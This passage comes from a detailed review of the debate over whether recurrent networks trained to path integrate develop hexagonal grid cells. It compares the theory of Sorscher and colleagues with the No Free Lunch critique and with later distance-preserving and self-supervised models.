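Orthonormality is a more troublesome assumption. When activity can take either sign, mixing the hidden maps is harmless, so we can assume they are orthonormal without loss of generality. This no longer holds when activity must be nonnegative, because mixing can introduce negative values. The assumption also becomes very restrictive, since two nonnegative maps have zero overlap only if the units never fire in the same place.

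Cells in a real module are not all orthogonal to one another, because their phases are so closely packed that many of their fields overlap. Even if activity could be negative, no more than six shifted copies of one lattice could be orthogonal, because all the copies are mixtures of the same three waves, each with a sine and a cosine part. Schaeffer and colleagues add that trained networks also violate the orthogonality assumption, since they contain several units with the same spacing and phase.

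The derivation of the hexagon avoids this difficulty because it covers a single hidden unit, which has no other units to overlap with. For many units, Sorscher and colleagues rely partly on simulations, in which a significant fraction of the maps are hexagonal. The theory is therefore better at explaining why one unit might have a lattice than why a population would form a module.

### What the theory leaves out

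The derivation doesn't include velocity. It starts from hidden maps that are already functions of position, but a recurrent network has no such maps before training. Its activity at first depends on the route as well as the destination, and it has to learn to respond the same way whichever route led there. This is the path-integration problem, which the theory assumes is already solved. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore call the theory "a theory of Fourier structure in supervised targets".

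This criticism is fair, and the single-layer networks support it because they developed hexagons without velocity input. If the theory is right about why hexagons form, finding them in a path integrator is not evidence that path integration requires them.

Sorscher and colleagues connect their equation to path integration in another way. With a rectifying nonlinearity and a limit on total activity, their equation has almost the same form as the one for a continuous attractor network. The target's correlation matrix Σ plays the role of the connections that hold the activity bump, and the two equations have the same stable patterns.

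But the patterns form in different places. In an attractor network, hexagonal bumps form at a single moment across a sheet of neurons, which stays the same size wherever the animal goes. In the theory of training, the pattern forms across the floor, so the room's size and shape can alter it, whereas real grid cells keep their spacing. The shared mathematics explains why both systems can produce hexagons, but it does not show that training builds an attractor network's circuit. Sorscher and colleagues say their theory does not explain how a trained network learns to stabilise its patterns and update them during movement.

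Requiring a network to integrate velocity also appears to change the hexagonal code it learns. Dorrell and Whittington report that when networks only encode position, their hexagonal units fall into two groups whose lattices are rotated by 30 degrees from each other, a pattern experimenters do not see in animals. Recurrent networks that also have to integrate velocity can develop a single group with a common orientation, a difference that a theory without movement cannot explain.

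The theory does not show that gradient descent in a recurrent network will find the best solution, even when that solution is hexagonal. Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on difference-of-Gaussians targets whose power lay on a suitable ring, and the networks developed hexagons only occasionally.

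## How often do hexagons appear when the settings change?

*No Free Lunch* reports the largest test of how dependably hexagons appear. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know how likely a recurrent network is to develop grid cells when trained to path integrate. They reused code from the earlier papers to train more than 11,000 networks on the standard task, changing the settings from run to run.

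| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Simple RNN, LSTM, and two other gated designs (GRU and UGRNN) |
| Nonlinearity | Sigmoid, tanh, ReLU, or none |
| Optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) | SGD, Adam, RMSProp |
| Target | Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates, or place cells shaped like a Gaussian, a difference of Gaussians (DoG) or a difference of softmaxes (DoS) |
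| Other | Dropout, initial weights, penalty on large weights, seed |

For the place-cell targets, they also varied the width of the bumps, whether that width was the same for all cells, the size of the surround relative to the centre, and the number of fields per cell. For DoG targets, they also varied the relative heights of the two Gaussians.

Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as successful at path integration if its position error was below 10 cm. They explained in an earlier preprint that they chose this limit because the method for reading position out of the network is noisy. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above a threshold (0.8 in the main comparison).

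The one-unit rule is lenient. If each unit in a network of 1,024 independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by accident, about 64% of networks would qualify. But the 0.8 threshold is far above the 0.37 that Banino and colleagues used, so a network with many moderately hexagonal units could fail. Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted the share of units above every possible threshold, so their comparison of targets does not depend on one cut-off.

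Most networks learned to track position, whichever target they were trained on, but few had even one unit that counted as grid-like. Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2023 that the DoS target, which produced most of the grid-like units, did not make networks better at path integration.

### Why the sweep does not give a base rate

Trying every combination of settings would have taken far too much computing, so Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grid cells. They point out that this choice favoured hexagons, which makes the low yield more striking.

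This also means the overall percentage depends on how the researchers divided up their runs, so it has no general meaning. Suppose half of all DoS networks develop hexagons and no other networks do. Then 10% of all networks will have hexagons if a fifth of the runs use DoS targets, and 40% will if four-fifths do, even though the networks behave the same way in both cases.

The same problem affects a claim in the paper's slides, where Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that grid-like units emerge in "a very small fraction of hyperparameter space". Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses before training. There is no natural way to measure the size of that space, because some settings, such as a bump's width, can take any value, while others, such as the optimiser, have only a few options. Comparisons that change one setting and keep the others fixed are more informative.

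### DoG and DoS targets

Cartesian, polar and Gaussian targets produced no grid cells in the sweep. DoS targets did, though not in every run.

While reproducing the earlier work, Schaeffer and colleagues found that several papers from Sorscher's group specified a DoG target whose two Gaussians had equal heights, but the code used a DoS target. The theory predicts no lattice when the heights are equal. Schaeffer and colleagues trained ReLU networks on the target as described, with various widths, and found none. This agrees with the theory, so the problem lies in the published descriptions. The 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues gives the DoS formula in its methods.

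A harder test for the theory varied the heights of the two Gaussians while keeping their widths at the values that worked best. The target's power falls on a suitable ring only for a range of height ratios spanning less than a factor of ten. No lattices appeared outside that range, as the theory predicts, but most networks within it had grid scores no better than those of blurred noise with its negative values removed, and well below those of DoS networks.

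Schaeffer and colleagues then searched the favourable range more densely, using heights that closely matched those of the DoS target. Of 1,086 runs, one had higher grid scores than the DoS networks. In that run the narrow Gaussian was 3.57 times as tall as the wide one, close to the ratio of 4 at which excitation and suppression balance. Two other runs with the same settings but different seeds scored poorly.

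With so many runs, one good result is weak evidence about the settings that produced it, especially when two repeats failed. The search as a whole is more informative. DoG and DoS targets have very similar correlation matrices, and the theory predicts the pattern from those matrices alone. If trained networks respond so differently to the two targets, something the theory leaves out must affect the pattern. A suitable ring of power appears to be necessary for hexagons in these networks, but it is not sufficient.

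DoS targets produce hexagons more reliably, but they do not guarantee them either. In their 2023 rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues report that the result still varies with the seed. The seed made little difference in the networks that Banino and colleagues retrained, but those networks had a different architecture.

### One spacing per network, set by the target

Schaeffer and colleagues studied the lattice spacing using only DoS targets, so that at least some networks would develop grid cells. They varied the width of the target's bumps and trained three networks at each width. The lattice spacing increased with bump width, as the theory predicts.

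In almost every run, the spacings of the units formed a single cluster, so these networks had at most one module, whereas an animal has several. Another research group independently reported the same result while the paper was under review.

Schaeffer and colleagues also treated networks trained with different widths as if they were the modules of one animal. They pooled the spacings, found the peaks in the distribution, and divided each peak by the one before. The ratios were closer to 1 than to the ratio of about 1.4 found in animals. This is weak evidence against the model, because the ratios depend on which widths the researchers chose. If spacing is proportional to width, for example, widths of 12 and 17 cm would give a ratio of 1.4. For the same reason, the model does not predict the ratio, so a match would not have been evidence for it either.

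No one disputes that the modules are missing. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Sorscher's group noted in 2019 that its framework does not produce them. Dorrell and Whittington describe the limitation as widespread, because most models that combine path integration with an efficient code for position also form only one module.

### The reply from Sorscher's group

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues answered the criticism in November 2022 in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, arguing that hexagons emerge robustly "precisely when prior theory predicts they should", and do not emerge when it predicts they should not. The more detailed account of their evidence given here is second-hand, mainly from the 2023 rejoinder by researchers on the other side of the dispute.

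The two groups disagree even about what the criticism was. Schaeffer and colleagues say in their rejoinder that the other group's reply took it as an accusation that earlier researchers fine-tuned their networks without saying so. They answer that deep learning always requires some tuning. They object that the earlier papers presented hexagons as a natural result of path integration, when the hexagons depended on an unusual target.

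That is partly an argument about presentation, but three of the disagreements concern what happens when a researcher changes a particular setting.

### How much can the target's width change?

In the original sweep, Schaeffer and colleagues varied the width of the DoS target's centre from 8 to 20 cm and found that modest changes could make the grid cells disappear. They say the reply claimed that the result was robust to width but showed results only for widths from 11 to 13 cm.

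The networks also differed in size, with 1,024 hidden units in the original experiments and 4,096 in the reply. This was the only difference that Schaeffer and colleagues could find in the published settings, so they repeated the full sweep with 4,096 units. The appearance of grid-like units was still highly sensitive to the width, although every network tracked position well. Network size therefore does not explain the disagreement.

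The two findings are compatible because hexagons can survive a change of 1 cm either side of 12 cm and still disappear after a larger one. Whether that counts as robust depends on how much variation the claim needs to cover. Sorscher and colleagues' 2023 table of settings lists a centre width of 20 cm, well outside the range that the reply reportedly tested.

Some sensitivity is to be expected from the theory, because the lattice has to fit in the room. For a balanced DoG target whose surround is twice as wide as its centre, the earlier calculation gives these predictions:

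| Width of centre | Predicted lattice spacing | Fields in a 2.2 m arena |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 0.60 m | about 15 |
| 11 cm | 0.83 m | about 8 |
| 13 cm | 0.98 m | about 6 |
| 20 cm | 1.51 m | 2 or 3 |

The spacing for a DoS target can differ somewhat but should change with width in much the same way. At a width of 20 cm, there would hardly be enough fields to show a lattice, so low grid scores would not count against the theory. At 8 cm, there is room for plenty of fields, and the theory gives no obvious reason for hexagons to disappear. Failures at narrow widths are therefore much stronger evidence against the theory than failures at wide ones.

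### Can Gaussian targets produce lattices?

The 2022 sweep produced no lattices with Gaussian targets, whereas Sorscher's group had reported square ones in 2019. The group responded to the criticism by releasing new code that produces square lattices from Gaussian targets.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined that code and found that it used a different kind of network. The square patterns were in a separate layer after an LSTM, as in the 2018 design, and the LSTM's recurrent units had no lattices. During training, dropout silenced half of the separate layer's units at each step.

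The training settings also differed. The 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues lists the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.01 for its square-lattice LSTM, but RMSProp and a learning rate of 0.0001 for the simple recurrent network with hexagons.

Schaeffer and colleagues then changed these settings in the new code. When they reduced or removed dropout, the lattices disappeared but the network tracked position just as well. Changing the learning rate or the optimiser could also remove the lattices. High dropout, a high learning rate and Adam all raised the units' scores for square symmetry. According to the rejoinder's text, none of the three improved path integration, but according to one of its figure captions, the higher learning rate did.

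Li and colleagues had seen a similar effect of the learning rate in 2020, when they reran the 2018 code. They associated hexagonal lattices with smooth progress during training and four-sided lattices with more abrupt progress. The theory leaves out the learning rate because it describes the best solution, not how training approaches it.

In the rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues also returned to the simple recurrent network, training it on Gaussian targets with widths from 5 to 50 cm in steps of 2.5 cm. They used ReLU units, which they say should give hexagons according to the theory, and tanh units, which should give squares. As a null model, they scored maps of filtered noise. As a positive control, they trained networks on a DoS target 12 cm wide to check that their procedure could detect lattices.

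The DoS networks scored higher than most of the noise maps, but the Gaussian networks did not. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite independent work by Xu and colleagues (2022), whose networks developed no lattices from Gaussian targets until the training included another requirement.

The remaining disagreement is narrower than it appears. In the code from Sorscher's group, square lattices can appear with Gaussian targets in one architecture with particular settings, but this does not show that the target is enough to produce them. According to the theory, the squares come from the longest waves that fit in the room. Dropout does not change those waves, yet removing it removes the lattices, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

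The groups disagree less about hexagons. Sorscher and colleagues wrote in 2023 that hexagons require both nonnegative activity and a centre-surround target. They do not claim that a Gaussian target is enough.

### Does nonnegative activity favour hexagons over squares?

According to the theory, preventing negative activity should favour hexagonal lattices over square ones. Sorscher and colleagues tested this by replacing tanh units with ReLU units in networks trained on a centre-surround target. They repeated the comparison with different strengths of penalty on large recurrent weights, and the average grid score was substantially higher with ReLU every time.

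Schaeffer and colleagues made the same change in networks trained on the best DoS target, with three seeds for each nonlinearity. They also found that ReLU raised scores for hexagonal symmetry, but it raised scores for square symmetry more, and the maps of high-scoring units showed square lattices. The same networks contained both hexagonal and square units.

These results are compatible, because the average grid score can rise even if square units also increase. Showing that nonnegativity favours hexagons over squares requires measuring both. The rejoinder measured both, and its result goes against the theory's prediction, although three seeds per nonlinearity is a small sample.

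This result may not count strongly against the theory, for two reasons. First, a small arena can favour some square units even with a centre-surround target. Second, longer training might have added some of the square units. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their networks 20 times as long as Sorscher and colleagues did, and argue that too little training therefore cannot explain the squares. But Sorscher and colleagues had found that units with irregular maps develop late, after many hexagonal units have formed. Scoring both symmetries at several points during training would show whether longer training added square units.

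### Which sensitivities are agreed?

Both groups agree that hexagons in these networks depend on the target and the nonlinearity, that the target's width sets the spacing, and that the networks do not form several modules. They disagree about how much the width can vary, whether Gaussian targets explain square lattices, and how well the theory predicts the outcome of training. Most of the DoG runs failed under conditions in which the theory predicts hexagons, which is the clearest evidence that it does not predict the outcome reliably.

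Later work by other researchers supports the view that path integration alone is not enough to produce grid cells. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that path integrates without grid cells. It concludes that learning them would require additional tasks or constraints, but does not rule out a role for grid cells in path integration in the brain. *Hexagons all the way down* describes the link between path integration and grid cells in early trained networks as weak. By contrast, *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing is explained by a neural sequence* acknowledges that the results often depend on specific settings, but still treats the trained networks as evidence that path integration is an important driver of grid cells.

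Dorrell and Whittington see the choice of a centre-surround target as a more serious problem than the need for fine-tuning, which they consider "clearly not fatal" because the brain could use the settings that work. Their point about fine-tuning is reasonable if the aim is to model the brain, since evolution could have found an unusual combination of settings and kept it. It gives less support to the claim that separately trained networks converge on the same solution even though nobody has selected their settings to produce it.

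## Was the hexagonal pattern built into the training target?

A result is fragile if the hexagons appear only with certain settings. It is circular if the researchers put the hexagonal pattern into the training target, because training then only reproduces it. A result can have either fault without the other. In *No Free Lunch*, Schaeffer and colleagues find both faults in the earlier work. Circularity is the more serious charge, and they write that implausible choices "intentionally bake grid-like units into the task-trained networks".

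The argument that the hexagonal pattern was built in rests on the ring of frequencies in a centre-surround target, which sets the lattice spacing before training begins. If the researcher supplies the frequency, we learn little about path integration from finding it in the trained units.

Sorscher and colleagues raised a similar objection to older models in their 2023 paper. They write that hand-designed attractor networks cannot show that hexagons are the best solution to any problem, because the designers assume the pattern when they tune the connections to a centre-surround shape. In the trained networks, the centre-surround shape is in the training target instead of in hand-set connections.

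Taken literally, though, "baked in" is too strong. No unit in the target has a lattice, and the ring of frequencies favours a spacing but no particular symmetry, so the hexagonal arrangement has to come from something else, such as nonnegative activity. If the target simply contained the hexagons, any network that learned it well should develop them. Most networks trained on suitable DoG targets do not, which counts against the charge of circularity.

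The remaining, narrower objection is that the preferred spacing comes from the target rather than the task. Researchers can test this by removing the task while keeping the target, or by changing the target while keeping the task.

### Separating the task from the target

Sorscher and colleagues had already run the first control with their single-layer networks, which developed hexagons without velocity input. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction*, Schaeffer and colleagues point to the same group's shallow autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input through a layer of hidden units. These networks receive one position at a time, so they have no movements to add up.

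The two groups agree about what this control means. Sorscher and colleagues say that the existence of grid cells does not by itself imply path integration, and they cite the model by Dordek and colleagues as a counterexample. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) also weakens the link to velocity input, because its grid-like and place-like units emerge together even without explicit motion input, as long as the network's successive observations change smoothly.

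In the second control, Schaeffer and colleagues started from the settings that had worked best, which included ReLU units and a DoS target with a centre 12 cm wide and a surround twice as wide. They made the target cells more varied, as real place cells are. Each cell had four fields on average instead of one. The centres ranged from 6 cm to 1 m wide, and the surrounds were 1.25 to 4.5 times as wide. The networks tracked position as accurately as before but learned no grid cells.

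The experiment changed several things at once. The theory suggests that extra fields should make little difference. If a cell's fields lie at random places and excitation balances suppression in each, the overlaps between different fields cancel on average, so the target's correlation matrix keeps its shape. Mixed widths should be more disruptive, because each width has its own ring, and many rings of different sizes add up to a spectrum with no clear preferred frequency.

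The widths also covered a very large range. About 85% of that range lies above 20 cm, and even if every target had the same width, one that large would predict a lattice with only two or three fields in the arena. The result shows that the hexagonal pattern disappears when widths vary this much. Widening the range in small steps would show how much variation is enough to remove it.

Together, the controls support the narrower criticism. Networks trained on a uniform centre-surround target can develop hexagonal patterns without path integration, and changing only the target can remove those patterns from networks that do path integrate.

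### Do real place cells resemble the target?

A target that produces hexagons would be easier to defend if the brain contained something like it. Sorscher and colleagues describe the centre-surround structure as a biological constraint, so Schaeffer and colleagues compared the target with recorded place cells in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*. They tested whether the place cell population is translation-invariant and whether each cell has a centre-surround shape.

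For the first test, Schaeffer and colleagues used data from 320 sessions of calcium imaging, which infers neural activity from fluorescence. They computed the correlation matrix Σ for each session. For positions along a line, translation invariance means that each diagonal of Σ is constant, because the entries on a diagonal compare places the same distance apart. They therefore measured how far Σ was from the closest matrix with constant diagonals.

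Suppose that Σ for three positions is

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Position 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Position 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

Positions 1 and 2 are as far apart as positions 2 and 3, but their correlations are 0.5 and 0.3. The closest matrix with constant diagonals replaces both with their average, 0.4. Four entries change by 0.1 each, so its distance from Σ is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2, or about 10% of the size of Σ measured the same way.

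Schaeffer and colleagues created a null model of 15,000 identical DoG cells that covered the space evenly. For every real session, they drew a random sample with the same number of cells and positions. The real and artificial populations differed on both measures, with p = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the distance and p = 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ for the distance relative to the size of Σ. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the real and artificial scores came from the same distribution.

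With 320 sessions, however, a tiny p-value does not show that the departure from invariance is large enough to prevent hexagons. The artificial cells also differed from the real ones in shape, which may account for some of the gap. The eigenvectors of Σ are more directly relevant because they are the patterns that should grow during training. In the four randomly chosen sessions shown in the paper, the leading eigenvectors were not periodic. A missing surround could cause that even if the population were perfectly uniform, but whatever the cause, the theory would not predict a hexagonal lattice from these place cells.

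The second assumption has a mathematical problem if the target consists of ordinary firing rates, which are never negative. Any map without negative values, such as a Gaussian bump, has at least as much power at zero frequency as at any other, so its power cannot peak on a ring of nonzero frequencies. The surround has to lie below some baseline, but place cells are mostly quiet outside their fields, so their firing has little room to drop.

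Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also looked at the voltage inside place cells below the firing threshold. In recordings from three earlier studies of CA1, a part of the hippocampus, they saw no centre-surround shape near the cells' fields. They compared selected cells by eye, so this is weaker evidence than the population test.

A third possibility is that the target represents only the input a place cell receives from grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues describe their recurrent networks in roughly these terms, with grid-like units exciting place cells whose fields are near the animal and inhibiting those whose fields are a little further away. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no dataset or technique that could test this. The voltage recordings don't rule it out, because a cell's other inputs could hide the inhibitory surround.

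The target does not have to resemble place cells. Sorscher and colleagues point out that any stable spatial responses with the same correlations would produce grid cells. For example, if a rotation matrix R mixes the target units, then (PR)(PR)ᵀ = PRRᵀPᵀ = PPᵀ, so the correlations stay the same even though the individual units may no longer look like place cells. Some other population in the brain could therefore provide the target, but until someone identifies one, the target remains the modeller's assumption.

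### What the defence can claim

Schaeffer and colleagues complain that the Highlights, Summary and Introduction of the 2023 paper stress path integration and leave out the special target. They are right, but the "In brief" box on the paper's first page says that nonnegative firing and centre-surround outputs "are essential". Readers of the whole paper would not conclude that path integration was enough.

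Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023), who belong to neither group, called the framework elegant in *NeuroAI: If grid cells are the answer, is path integration the question?*, a commentary in *Current Biology*. They credited Sorscher and colleagues with identifying the choices that produce hexagons. They also listed open problems: the model learns only one spacing, its learning algorithm and task are biologically implausible, and the hippocampal region does much more than navigate. They asked whether path integration is the only function of grid cells. Their list does not mention whether real place cells have a suppressive surround, although the hexagons depend on it.

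Dorrell and Whittington raise that problem. They note that Gaussians fit place cells better than DoG curves do, and that many more realistic targets fail to produce grid cells. They add that the need for a surround could be an interesting prediction about how place cells relate to grid cells, but that no current evidence supports it.

The best argument that the pattern was not entirely built into the target is that lattices can develop a common orientation when a network also has to integrate velocity. Without that requirement, they form two groups with different orientations. The target has no preferred direction, so it does not explain the difference.

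Path integration favors a shared lattice because it makes the code easier to update during movement. A code that only had to represent position would usually do better with rotated or irregular patterns, since cells that share a lattice all fail to distinguish the same places. Dorrell and Whittington therefore take the alignment, rather than the hexagons alone, as a sign of path integration.

Grid cells within a real module are not perfectly aligned. A 2025 study, cited by a referee of Dorrell and Whittington's review, found small but robust differences in their orientation and spacing. The networks of Sorscher and colleagues showed a loosely similar spread. This match is more impressive than the match in spacing, because nobody built the spread into the training target.

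### Would anyone have predicted grid cells?

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that trained networks would very probably not have predicted grid cells if neuroscientists had not already discovered them. This can't be tested directly, but the experiments make it a reasonable guess. A researcher who had never heard of grid cells would probably have started with coordinates or Gaussian place cells as the target, and neither produced grid cells in the sweep. The researcher would have had no obvious reason to add a suppressive surround or to prefer the few networks with hexagons over others that tracked position equally well.

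Theories that assumed path integration from the start did not fully meet this demanding standard either. According to Dorrell and Whittington, a hand-designed model from before the discovery of grid cells proposed that neurons encode space periodically, but with square lattices. Later attractor models took the hexagons as known, but they predicted that grid cells would keep their relationships to one another across environments and during sleep, and experiments confirmed this. A model that assumes the hexagons can therefore still be informative if it predicts something else.

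One referee made a sharper version of this criticism in their report. Researchers who know the biological constraints can use a trained network to test whether a proposed function leads to grid cells, and researchers who know the function can use one to search for the constraints that grid cells require. The referee argued that doing both at once biases the result, because researchers can adjust the constraints until the proposed function appears to succeed.

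In their reply, Dorrell and Whittington reject this division. They argue that almost every theory has parameters, and that a theory that works only for certain values is correct only within that range. They think modellers should sweep the parameters and limit their claims accordingly. That is sound advice for building a useful model of grid cells, but it does not remove the referee's objection to inferring function. If researchers choose a target because it produces hexagons, the hexagons cannot be evidence that path integration produced them.

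### Many objectives and many solutions

Schaeffer and colleagues end with two general obstacles to learning about the brain from trained networks. Different objectives can have the same solution, so matching the brain's responses with a network is not enough to tell what the brain is optimising. Even a network with the right objective may reach a different solution from the brain's, because an objective can have many solutions.

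In its general form, the first obstacle applies to almost any inference from an effect to its cause, so it would be a poor reason to give up on these models. It matters here because the controls show that a network can develop hexagons either by reconstructing place cells or by integrating velocity. More detailed observations can narrow the choice. Two groups of lattices 30 degrees apart would point to place-cell reconstruction, while a single orientation would point to velocity integration. Dorrell and Whittington likewise argue that a few properties of grid cells have been enough to reject many theories.

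Evidence from animals can also help, but it is less decisive than Dorrell and Whittington's review first suggested. The referees thought the review overstated how firmly experiments tie grid cells to path integration, and the two agreed to tone down those passages. Disrupting grid cells impairs path integration, but the interventions are not perfectly precise.

The second obstacle matters more for convergence. Most networks in the sweep solved the same task without hexagons, so knowing the task was not enough to predict how their units would respond. Extra constraints, such as nonnegative activity, can reduce the number of good solutions, but they need as much justification as the task. Schaeffer and colleagues expect different systems to agree unit by unit only when the demands of the task outweigh everything specific to each system, and path integration alone is not demanding enough to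 meet that condition.

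## Which requirements produce grid cells more dependably?

Newer models drop the centre-surround target and start from what a useful code for position has to do. The code should let the animal update its estimate of where it is after any step, and it should give different positions clearly different activity, using a limited number of neurons whose firing rates cannot be negative. Researchers have turned these requirements into equations in several ways, and most versions produce hexagonal lattices. Two also produce several modules, which the earlier networks did not.

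### One update rule for every position

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, required each step to change the code in the same way everywhere. For every step Δx, there must be a single matrix W(Δx) that satisfies

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx)g(x)

at every position x. A system with such a code can path integrate by multiplying its activity by the matrix for each step it takes, even in a place it has never visited.

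This rule restricts the rate maps. Suppose position is an angle θ on a ring, and two units have activities cos(nθ) and sin(nθ) for some whole number n. A step of Δθ rotates this pair of activities by the angle nΔθ, wherever the step begins, so the same rotation matrix works at every position. Dorrell and colleagues use representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes transformations as matrices, to show that any code obeying the rule is a mixture of such waves. Each wave needs a sine and a cosine, so a code with N neurons must contain fewer than N/2 different waves.

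Here the waves come from path integration, whereas in the theory of Sorscher and colleagues they came from correlations in the training target. This difference removes one reason for calling the result circular.

Random mixtures of waves also obey the rule, so Dorrell and colleagues added two more requirements. Each neuron's activity must be nonnegative, with a fixed average squared value. The code must also minimise a separation loss, averaged over pairs of positions x and x′:

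loss = average of χ(x, x′) · exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²)

The exponential is 1 when two positions have identical activity and close to 0 when their activities differ by much more than σ. The weight χ is close to 0 for positions so near each other that the animal does not need to distinguish them. The average gives more weight to places the animal visits often.

Dorrell and colleagues explain the outcome in four steps:

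1. **Lattices.** As in the explanation of hexagons by Dordek and colleagues, the best map needs only a small added constant to stay nonnegative. Adding waves whose frequencies are multiples of the others reduces that constant by raising the lowest points of the map. The resulting map is a lattice.
2. **Modules.** All the neurons have to share a small set of waves. Shifted copies of one lattice contain the same waves with different phases, so a whole module uses no more waves than a single neuron does.
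3. **Hexagons.** Very long waves barely change across the area the animal visits, and very short ones separate positions it does not need to distinguish. This leaves a band of useful frequencies, and a hexagonal arrangement fits the most waves into it.
4. **Several modules.** Two lattices whose spacings have a simple ratio often repeat together, so they give many positions the same activity. Separate modules can avoid simple ratios between them while keeping the regular lattice within each one.

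The corridor example illustrates the last step. Rings that repeat every four and every six positions use ten cells in total and distinguish only 12 positions, while rings that repeat every three and every seven positions use the same number of cells and distinguish 21.

Dorrell and colleagues optimised the code numerically without specifying the number of modules, and the neurons formed three modules of roughly hexagonal cells. More neurons or a smaller σ gives more modules. If σ is very large, a single module is best.

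They also removed each of the three requirements in turn, using a small space with periodic boundaries, and none of the reduced versions produced grid cells. Without nonnegativity, the maps were irregular mixtures of waves. Without the separation loss, the maps also looked random, with a large constant keeping them above zero. Without the update rule, the neurons had randomly scattered firing fields, rather like grid cells with their fields shuffled. Models with centre-surround targets had failed this last comparison.

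The researcher still supplies a preferred range of frequencies, but it now comes from how far the animal roams and how finely it needs to distinguish positions, both of which can be defined without reference to grid cells. A more serious limitation is that Dorrell and colleagues optimized the waves directly instead of training a recurrent network, so their result cannot show that training would find the same code. Their argument that hexagonal modules are the best solution is also heuristic, not a proof, though it agrees with their simulations.

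### Training a network without a target

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues ran the missing training experiment in *Self-supervised learning of representations for space generates multi-modular grid cells* (2023). Their network is one of the most successful replacements for the earlier networks, which several of them had criticized in *No Free Lunch*. Self-supervised training teaches the network to satisfy conditions on its own activity, rather than to reproduce place cells or coordinates.

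As Dorrell and Whittington describe it, the network uses ReLU units and a different recurrent weight matrix for each movement. Its activity vector always has length one, and training minimises three losses:

- a separation loss, which keeps the activity at different positions apart
- a distance-preserving loss, which makes equal steps in the room produce equal changes in activity
- a capacity loss, which limits how much of the network's range of activity the code uses

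The trained network develops several modules, and the units in each share an orientation. The separation loss probably produces the multiple modules, because distance-preserving models without it form only one unless their designers divide the units into groups beforehand. This loss has the same nonlinear form as the one in the 2022 theory. The two models therefore both support the claim that training can find the code, but they are not independent evidence that this loss is the right one.

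### Preserving distances

Distance preservation can also produce hexagons without a separation loss. The requirement is that a short step should change the population's activity by an amount proportional to the step's length, whatever its direction:

‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ s‖Δx‖

where s is a constant. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, built this into the recurrent update. Before each step, their network rescales the input velocity to cancel any difference in how strongly the activity responds to movement in different directions. An earlier version of the approach had enforced the condition with an extra loss.

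The target was a set of ordinary Gaussian place cells, which on their own produced no lattices in the large sweep. With the rescaling, a linear network reached a grid score of 0.86 and a nonlinear one 0.87. More than 80% of units in each network passed the threshold of 0.37, compared with 25% in the 2018 DeepMind network. Without the rescaling, the units formed stripes or other non-hexagonal patterns.

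Hexagons also appeared with two nonlinearities, with modules of 12, 24 or 36 units, and when the network learned s. These results are encouraging, but they cover far fewer settings than the 11,000 runs of *No Free Lunch*.

Xu and colleagues specified the modules by hand, dividing the units into blocks and applying the rescaling to each block separately. Training produced the spacings, which cluster around 0.47, 0.77 and 1.01. The paper reports ratios of 1.37 and 1.31 between successive clusters and compares them with those in rodents, but the first two average spacings give a ratio of 1.64.

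Their theoretical argument also has a gap. They show that the two shortest shifts that leave the pattern unchanged must be equally long, and conclude that the lattice is either square or hexagonal. That doesn't follow, because two equally long shortest shifts can be at any angle from 60 to 90 degrees. They favor hexagons over squares by arguing that a hexagonal lattice fits more waves into the range needed to reproduce the Gaussian target.

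A simpler reason to prefer hexagons is that they preserve distance more evenly across directions when steps are longer. In a module with evenly spread phases, each wave adds an amount proportional to 1 − cos(k·Δx) to the squared change in activity. For very short steps, two waves at right angles (a square code) and three waves 60 degrees apart (a hexagonal code) both preserve distance equally well in every direction. But when a step is a quarter of a wavelength long, activity in the square code changes about 5% more along the diagonal than along one of the waves. In the hexagonal code, the largest difference between directions is about 0.1%.

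Preserving distance does not require movement, so Pettersen and colleagues could test it without path integration. According to Dorrell and Whittington, Pettersen's group optimised a nonnegative code whose activity vector had length one, using a distance-preserving loss and a term based on the sum of the firing rates. Hexagons appeared, again with two orientations 30 degrees apart. Adding path integration again gave a single aligned module.

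Dorrell and Whittington also show that this loss selects a preferred frequency, much as a centre-surround target does. The loss applies mainly to pairs of positions within a distance that the researcher chooses. Waves much longer than that distance barely change between those positions, while much shorter waves make nearby positions look too different. The loss is therefore lowest on a ring of frequencies whose radius depends on the chosen distance. If the distance is much larger than the room, place cells become the best code. Distance-preserving models avoid an implausible target, but the researcher still sets the lattice spacing by choosing this distance.

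It is also unclear how well real grid cells preserve distance. Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues (2023) reviewed evidence against the idea that grid cells provide a single measure of distance for the whole environment. That idea fits recordings from empty boxes but not those from more natural settings, where the lattice can be distorted. The equation above concerns only short steps, so a model could let s vary from place to place. A model that keeps s constant throughout a large environment would be harder to defend.

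### Separating the effects of path integration and the loss

In their 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington compared the requirements by changing them one at a time. They optimised a nonnegative code with activity of length one, using either a linear or a nonlinear loss, with or without requiring path integration. They enforced path integration with the matrix rule from the 2022 model.

The linear loss rewards each pair of positions in proportion to the squared distance between their activities, so it keeps rewarding further separation even when the positions are already easy to tell apart. The nonlinear loss is the separation loss, which gives almost no further reward once the two activities are much more than σ apart.

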